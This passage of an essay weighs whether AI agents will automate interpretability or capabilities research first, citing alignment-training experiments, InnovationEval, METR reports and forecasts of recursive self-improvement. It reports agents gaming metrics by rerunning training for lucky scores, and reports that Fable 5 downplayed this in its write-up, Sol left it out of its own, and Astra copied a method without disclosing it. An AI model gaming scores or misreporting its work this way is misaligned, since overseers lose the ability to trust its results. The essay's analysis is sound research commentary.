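If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% after, g would be 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their g values, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of g₁ × g₂ × g₃. For g values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.42, but the geometric mean is 0.26. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero, so agents couldn't succeed by exploiting just one.

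Chen and colleagues then tested whether the improvements generalised. On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten problems. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a third test, another AI invented new scenarios and tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation, and the trained models behaved better in almost every comparison. When agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise.

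In the eight hours they were allowed, the researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But this comparison favored the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. In a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues gave agents a researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

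For these problems, people seem to have contributed more by building the tests than by suggesting solutions. They chose the ten problems, set the rules and inspected around 25 questions and 25 model responses from every benchmark before accepting it. The tests also required methods to preserve the model's general abilities, but they could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Every method passed, even though scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

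Agents cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly by training the same model again, hoping for a higher score by luck. Interpretability agents can benefit from luck in the same way.

The approach may also work on much stronger models. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. These scores came from automated conversations, so they are only a proxy for how the models would behave in real use.

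### A cheap check that is hard to fool

In all three fields, an agent can easily check whether its work has succeeded, and bad work is unlikely to pass the test. This fits Carlsmith's ordering of research by how easily people can evaluate it. People had less to do where the tests were better. They did very little for Fermat's theorem, gave some guidance and review for decompilation, and did a good deal of work on the tests themselves for alignment training. But three cases can't establish a rule, and these have other things in common. For example, all the work happens on a computer, and people had already done preparatory work in each field.

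That preparation may matter almost as much as the check. The agents had Wiles's argument to follow, volunteers' code to finish, and a large literature on training methods to draw on. On the flattery problem, 98% of the agents' methods were based on one published approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the agents' score on that problem fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this compares only one run of each version. Interpretability has many published methods for finding circuits and labelling features, but researchers still disagree about which units to study and what a good explanation is.

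The parts of interpretability differ greatly in how well agents can check their work:

| Part of the work | Cheap check | How bad work can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a lie detector | Accuracy on a benchmark | The benchmark may leave out strategic deception |
| Predicting the effect of a change to a prompt | Make the change and run the model | Hard to fool on new prompts |
| Finding a circuit's components | Faithfulness ratio | The ratio depends on the type of ablation |
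| Labelling a feature | Detection or simulation score | Vague labels can score well |
| Explaining what a circuit computes | Interventions | Several explanations can fit |
| Choosing the question and interpreting the result | None | A reviewer may be persuaded by a plausible account |

The check in the second row comes closest to Lean or a byte comparison. The agent predicts what will happen, then an experiment shows whether it was right, and argument can't change the result. But this check rewards good predictions however the agent makes them. In the CHIVE test, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits just as well without tools for reading the model's activations. An agent trained on this check might therefore get very good at predicting how models behave without doing any interpretability.

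The first row is also promising, because it has the same form as the alignment experiment, where a finding from interpretability has already proved useful. To protect models against jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. They only needed to see whether the benchmark scores went up, not to explain why the edits worked.

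So AI is already further ahead in formal proof and matching decompilation than in interpretability as a whole. Some parts of interpretability could still be automated early, but these cases give little reason to expect that the parts that produce explanations will be among them.

### Can a solved problem be a poor sign of understanding?

Even in mathematics, a test that is almost impossible to cheat can fail to measure what people care about. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Tao, one of the 25, published their statement on his blog (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but call this "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

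The medallists explain that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until, ideally, students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies often announce solutions too quickly for anyone to pick out the new ideas. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers could damage the process that turns solutions into understanding.

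The administrator of decomp.dev made a complaint similar to the one about mathematics. The site showed how much of each game volunteers had decompiled, which kept them motivated when every fraction of a per cent took effort. Koebler reports that the administrator felt AI had turned this into "a hollow numbers game".

*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two mathematicians' replies to the medallists. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that the idea of mathematical understanding has always changed, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. On this view, machine-checked proofs give them more to build on. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but finds it strange to blame machines for producing output efficiently when universities have for decades judged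 mathematicians by the number of papers they publish.

Nguyen's reply is stronger for mathematics than for interpretability. A proof that nobody understands still shows that a theorem is true, and other mathematicians can rely on it. If nobody understands an explanation of how a language model works, that explanation could serve the pragmatic aim but not the ambitious one. Doğan's point applies to both fields. In interpretability, for example, a researcher who publishes a higher detection score may get credit even if nobody has learned how the model works.

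The medallists' proxy, solving famous problems, also worked well for a long time, because people could hardly solve one without learning something new. That link weakened only when AI began solving problems too. Interpretability's proxies were unreliable from early on, as the high scores for random networks showed.

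## Would capabilities research be automated first?

Capabilities research, which aims to make AI models more able, has a more dependable proxy than interpretability does. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its *loss* is its average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log₂ P(tokenᵢ)

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 1/8, its loss is 3 bits per token. If better training raises that probability to 1/4, the loss falls to 2 bits. Any training script can report the loss, and a model that lowers it on text it hasn't seen must have learned something about such text. A feature's label, by contrast, can get a good detection score because it is vague.

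Researchers can even train agents to lower the loss. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* describes training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to improve a script that trains a GPT-style language model. Qwen3-14B lowered the loss by 3.1% at best, compared with 2.8% for an agent from Andrej Karpathy, who created the benchmark. The same software works on any task for which someone supplies a file to edit, a way to run experiments and a score. An interpretability researcher could use it to reduce an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but not to find out what a circuit computes, because nobody has a way to score that task that an agent couldn't game.

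### Six factors

The metric is one of several things that affect how soon AI could take over each field.

| Factor | Interpretability | Capabilities research | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the metric | Many scores, most of which can reward wrong explanations | Loss and benchmark scores | Capabilities |
| Cost and length of experiments | Often minutes or hours on a finished model | Often minutes or hours on a small model, much longer for a large training run | Interpretability |
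| Distance from small tests to real effect | Easy to repeat on a large model, hard to tell whether anyone understands it better | Needs a large training run, which then shows whether the method worked | Neither |
| Share of engineering | Large, but nobody has measured it | Large, but nobody has measured it | Neither |
| Training data for agents | Few ready-made tasks | Many tasks that a program can grade | Capabilities |
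| Money and staff | A small part of companies' research | Most of it | Capabilities |

The factors aren't equally important, and some depend on others. For example, companies have plenty of graded tasks for capabilities research partly because the field has clear metrics. Counting rows therefore wouldn't show which field would be automated first.

### What finished models save

One reason interpretability might be automated first is that it can study models someone else has already paid to train. Repeating the study of how chat training changes a model's features would cost about $540, not counting its unpublished experiments. In InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a training technique, each agent got 3,000 GPU-hours, worth $9,000 at the same price per GPU-hour.

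The saving is larger when researchers check whether a result holds for a large model. A training method that helps a small model is of little use to an AI company until it also helps a large one, and finding out can take an expensive training run. Some methods may help only above a certain size. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that if much of the field's progress depends on such methods, that progress might be much slower without ever larger training runs. An interpretability researcher can test a finding on a large model by running the model, which costs far less than training it.

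This advantage would grow as AI labour became cheaper. If agents could do all the thinking and coding instantly, a study with ten half-hour experiments, each depending on the one before, would take five hours. A new training method that needed the same ten experiments and then a three-week training run would take more than three weeks. Interpretability could therefore be slower to automate at first and still overtake capabilities research later, once waiting for experiments and training runs takes longer than the thinking and coding.

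But capabilities researchers do much of their work on small models too. In the experiment where Claude agents outscored 28 human safety researchers, each training run took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and agents doing capabilities research could use runs just as short. A company can also combine many changes that worked on small models and test them in one large run. So the cost of large runs limits how quickly a company can confirm its agents' ideas much more than how quickly the agents can try them.

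### Practice and money

AI has improved fastest at work that a program can grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. Companies targeted both fields, and software can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts). Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

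AI's improving programming ability helps capabilities research directly, because writing faster training code is programming. It also helps interpretability, but mostly with routine engineering such as writing ablation code. An agent can practise programming on millions of problems, but it has far fewer on which to practise choosing between two explanations of a circuit.

The difference in spending is harder to measure, since companies don't publish separate budgets for the two fields. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This includes running its models for customers, so only part of it pays for research. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, enough to pay for all 78 of Claude Code's Pando experiments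 about 38 times.

### What METR found in November 2026

In work METR published that month, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the AI capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Their update of METR's time horizons added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

The models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America. They failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is much like designing an experiment to distinguish between two explanations, since both require the researcher to foresee how a result could mislead. Capabilities researchers need this skill too, but they can often try a change and look at the loss instead.

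METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 fits this pattern. Before Anthropic released the model, METR judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development.

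The broadest finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It measured this partly with an index that combines many benchmark results. METR thinks research by AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

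AI may have contributed less than the twofold figure suggests. If AI caused only slightly more than half of the increase, progress would have been almost 1.5 times as fast as before without it, so AI made research about a third faster. If AI caused the whole increase, it doubled the pace. Outsiders can't narrow this range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

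Davidson takes the result as evidence against the view that computing power strictly limits research, because progress sped up when growth in labour did, even though growth in computing power did not. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later. The result weakens the argument that expensive training runs will let interpretability be automated first, at least for the next few doublings in the amount of AI labour.

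Even a doubling is a long way from automating the whole field. If output depends only on labour, a team doubles it once AI does about 53% of the work 20 times faster:

1 / (0.47 + 0.53/20) ≈ 2

This may explain why METR's finding is consistent with the much less impressive figures Naam collected from OpenAI and Google. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, and his ratios imply that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Agents at that level can still speed up research a lot if people divide the work into small tasks and check the results.

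Nobody could make a similar estimate for interpretability, because the field has no index that rises when researchers understand models better. Agents may already be speeding up interpretability as much as capabilities research. But a company that can see capabilities research getting faster has a better reason to spend more on automating it.

### Can agents invent a training technique?

An agent in the NanoGPT speedrun only has to improve something that already works. Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether an agent can carry out a whole research project, including coming up with the idea. Owen and Bye describe its first round, which is based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for the tested models to have seen it.

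Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to develop a new way of training an existing language model further. They started from a strong older method and had no access to the internet. Epoch AI then compared their improvement with SDPO's:

share of the gain = (agent's score − older method's score) / (SDPO's score − older method's score)

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and Sol had also repeated nearly identical training runs to benefit from chance. When Epoch AI excluded the gain from those repeats and compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the share fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

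Repeating a run and keeping the best score can make a useless method look good. If a method has no effect but its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true score on average. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. Even with a clear metric, a person still had to check how the agents got their scores.

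Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose more recent training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without saying so, but still didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate test, Fable 5 was given the text of the paper and didn't match SDPO either.

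So a lack of ideas was only part of the problem. When a new method fails at first, the researcher has to work out whether the idea is wrong, the code has a bug or the settings need adjusting. Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO even though the method had been published, which was good reason to think it worked. An agent testing its own idea wouldn't have that evidence.

The strongest agents couldn't invent SDPO or fully reproduce it, yet Qwen3-14B, a small and much weaker model that people trained with SDPO, learned to lower the loss steadily through routine optimisation. In that kind of work, most changes to the script are small, and the loss shows almost at once whether they helped. A new technique may need many changes before it shows any benefit, so the agent has to decide without a useful score whether to continue.

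InnovationEval has covered only one technique so far, and Owen and Bye describe the results as early. They add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier. The test is therefore little help in predicting when agents will succeed. But it suggests that clear metrics have put capabilities research ahead mainly in optimisation, which is only part of the field.

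Interpretability agents have shown a similar weakness. In the Pando experiments, Claude Code found better ways to use an existing signal from the model's internals but didn't discover a new one. It seems that agents in both fields can improve a method people give them but have trouble inventing one.

### The shared-skill objection

If the same weakness holds agents back in both fields, overcoming it in one should soon help in the other. OpenAI makes this point about the automated AI researcher it plans to build by March 2028, which it says "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The company reported in September 2026 that it had already built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and nothing in that description is specific to capabilities research.

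The length of any lead would depend on how much more able an agent has to be in the harder field. Suppose that one field needs a time horizon *k* times as long as the other. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the lead is

3.6 × log₂(k) months

A twofold difference gives a lead of less than four months, a tenfold difference about a year, and a hundredfold difference about two years.

METR's data are consistent with either a short or a long gap between automating capabilities research and automating interpretability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends across several fields, but at different levels. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Interpretability and capabilities research are both machine learning and use much the same code and tools, so their horizons are probably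 relatively close. But METR's own tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and nobody has measured the horizon for interpretability.

If capabilities research were automated first, the faster progress that followed could also shorten its lead over interpretability. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it didn't keep accelerating. A lead of one year at the current pace would then last four to six months.

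Forecasts for the two fields also overlap. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Jacob Pfau's forecast for open-ended interpretability research covers 2027 to 2030. Both forecasts extend recent trends well beyond current abilities, and they define automation differently, so they are weak evidence about which field would be automated first. They don't suggest that either field will be automated many years before the other.

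### Can preparation widen the lead?

The objection assumes that an agent with the right general skills can start working in either field immediately. Marius Hobbhahn argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that much of the safety work needs preparation. Different kinds of safety work become possible at different levels of AI ability, and he wants researchers to be ready to use the first model that can help with each. Otherwise they lose time, and the next model is less safe than it could have been.

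He suggests building systems that can switch to a new model as soon as it comes out, much as a coding tool improves on the day its underlying model does. In interpretability, each new model could take over more of the labelling and checking of features. Researchers could also write up well-defined projects in advance. A good list of projects becomes more valuable once carrying them out takes little effort, especially if agents can work on many in parallel.

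Preparation could have a larger effect than any difference in the skills the two fields require. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post thought that setting up the necessary software could take over two years. By the formula above, a two-year delay has the same effect as a hundredfold difference in the required time horizon. But the commenter was trying to start an organisation for this work and raising money for such software, so they had a reason to stress how much of it was needed. More capable agents can also presumably build a lot of it themselves.

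Capabilities research has a head start in this kind of preparation. Hobbhahn assumes that AI companies will automate it anyway and that safety work is already neglected by comparison. He imagines a $2.5 million grant to automate one safety idea, with $1 million for staff and the rest for computing. Anthropic now spends that much on computing and infrastructure about every half hour.

Hobbhahn is arguing about what people should do, not predicting that interpretability will be automated first. The commenter was already mentoring a project in which agents tried autoencoder variants and ran a standard benchmark on them. For entirely new approaches, Hobbhahn thinks the best preparation is to clarify how to evaluate them, which researchers had struggled to do for about five years. More money would pay for many more autoencoder variants, but it might not solve the evaluation problem.

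Companies might also invest in interpretability for the commercial reasons that Pfau gives, even if arguments about safety don't persuade them. For instance, a method that predicted which training data would most improve a skill would save a company expensive training runs. Some of the money that now goes to capabilities research could then go to interpretability.

But a method that does this is also a capabilities method. Another commenter on Hobbhahn's post worried that automated interpretability would be especially likely to set off recursive self-improvement before anyone had worked out the theory needed to keep the resulting systems safe. The commenter didn't explain how, but agents could use what they learn about how a model works to design a better one. The commercial uses that might help interpretability catch up would then also speed up capabilities research, making it hard for interpretability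 to get far ahead.

Even a short lead could matter. Hobbhahn thinks a period of three months to three years may largely decide whether AI turns out very well or very badly. He would like safety research to stay at least a few months ahead, so that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe.

### A test of both fields

Nobody seems to have published a study that tests the same agents on comparable tasks from both fields. The existing results use different models, budgets and metrics, so the 15% from InnovationEval can't be compared with any number from Pando.

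A fair test could use recent papers that the agents haven't seen, pairing each interpretability paper with a capabilities paper that took people about as long. Separate copies of an agent would attempt two versions of each paper, with the same computing budget. In the *routine* version, the agent would get the paper's method and have to make it work. In the *open* version, it would get only the problem and the best earlier result. As in InnovationEval, the agent's score would be the share of the human improvement it achieved. The final scoring would happen only once, on new models or data, so that repeating runs wouldn't help.

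The test could only include interpretability papers with predictions that an experiment can check, such as how a certain intervention changes a model's answers. That would exclude much of the field's hardest work, so the test would tend to make interpretability look easier to automate than it is. If AI still did better on capabilities research, that would be strong evidence that capabilities research is easier to automate.

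If agents matched the human result on 50% of the papers in one field and 30% in the other, the test would need about 90 papers from each field to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 3,000 GPU-hours per attempt, testing one agent on both versions would cost about $3.2 million.

The two versions could produce different results. If capabilities research led only in the routine version, the likely reasons would be its clearer metrics and the agents' greater practice at it. A tie in the open version would support the shared-skill objection. Researchers could also give some copies of the agent better interpretability tools and a few weeks of training on practice problems. If that closed the gap, the order of automation would depend largely on where companies chose to invest.
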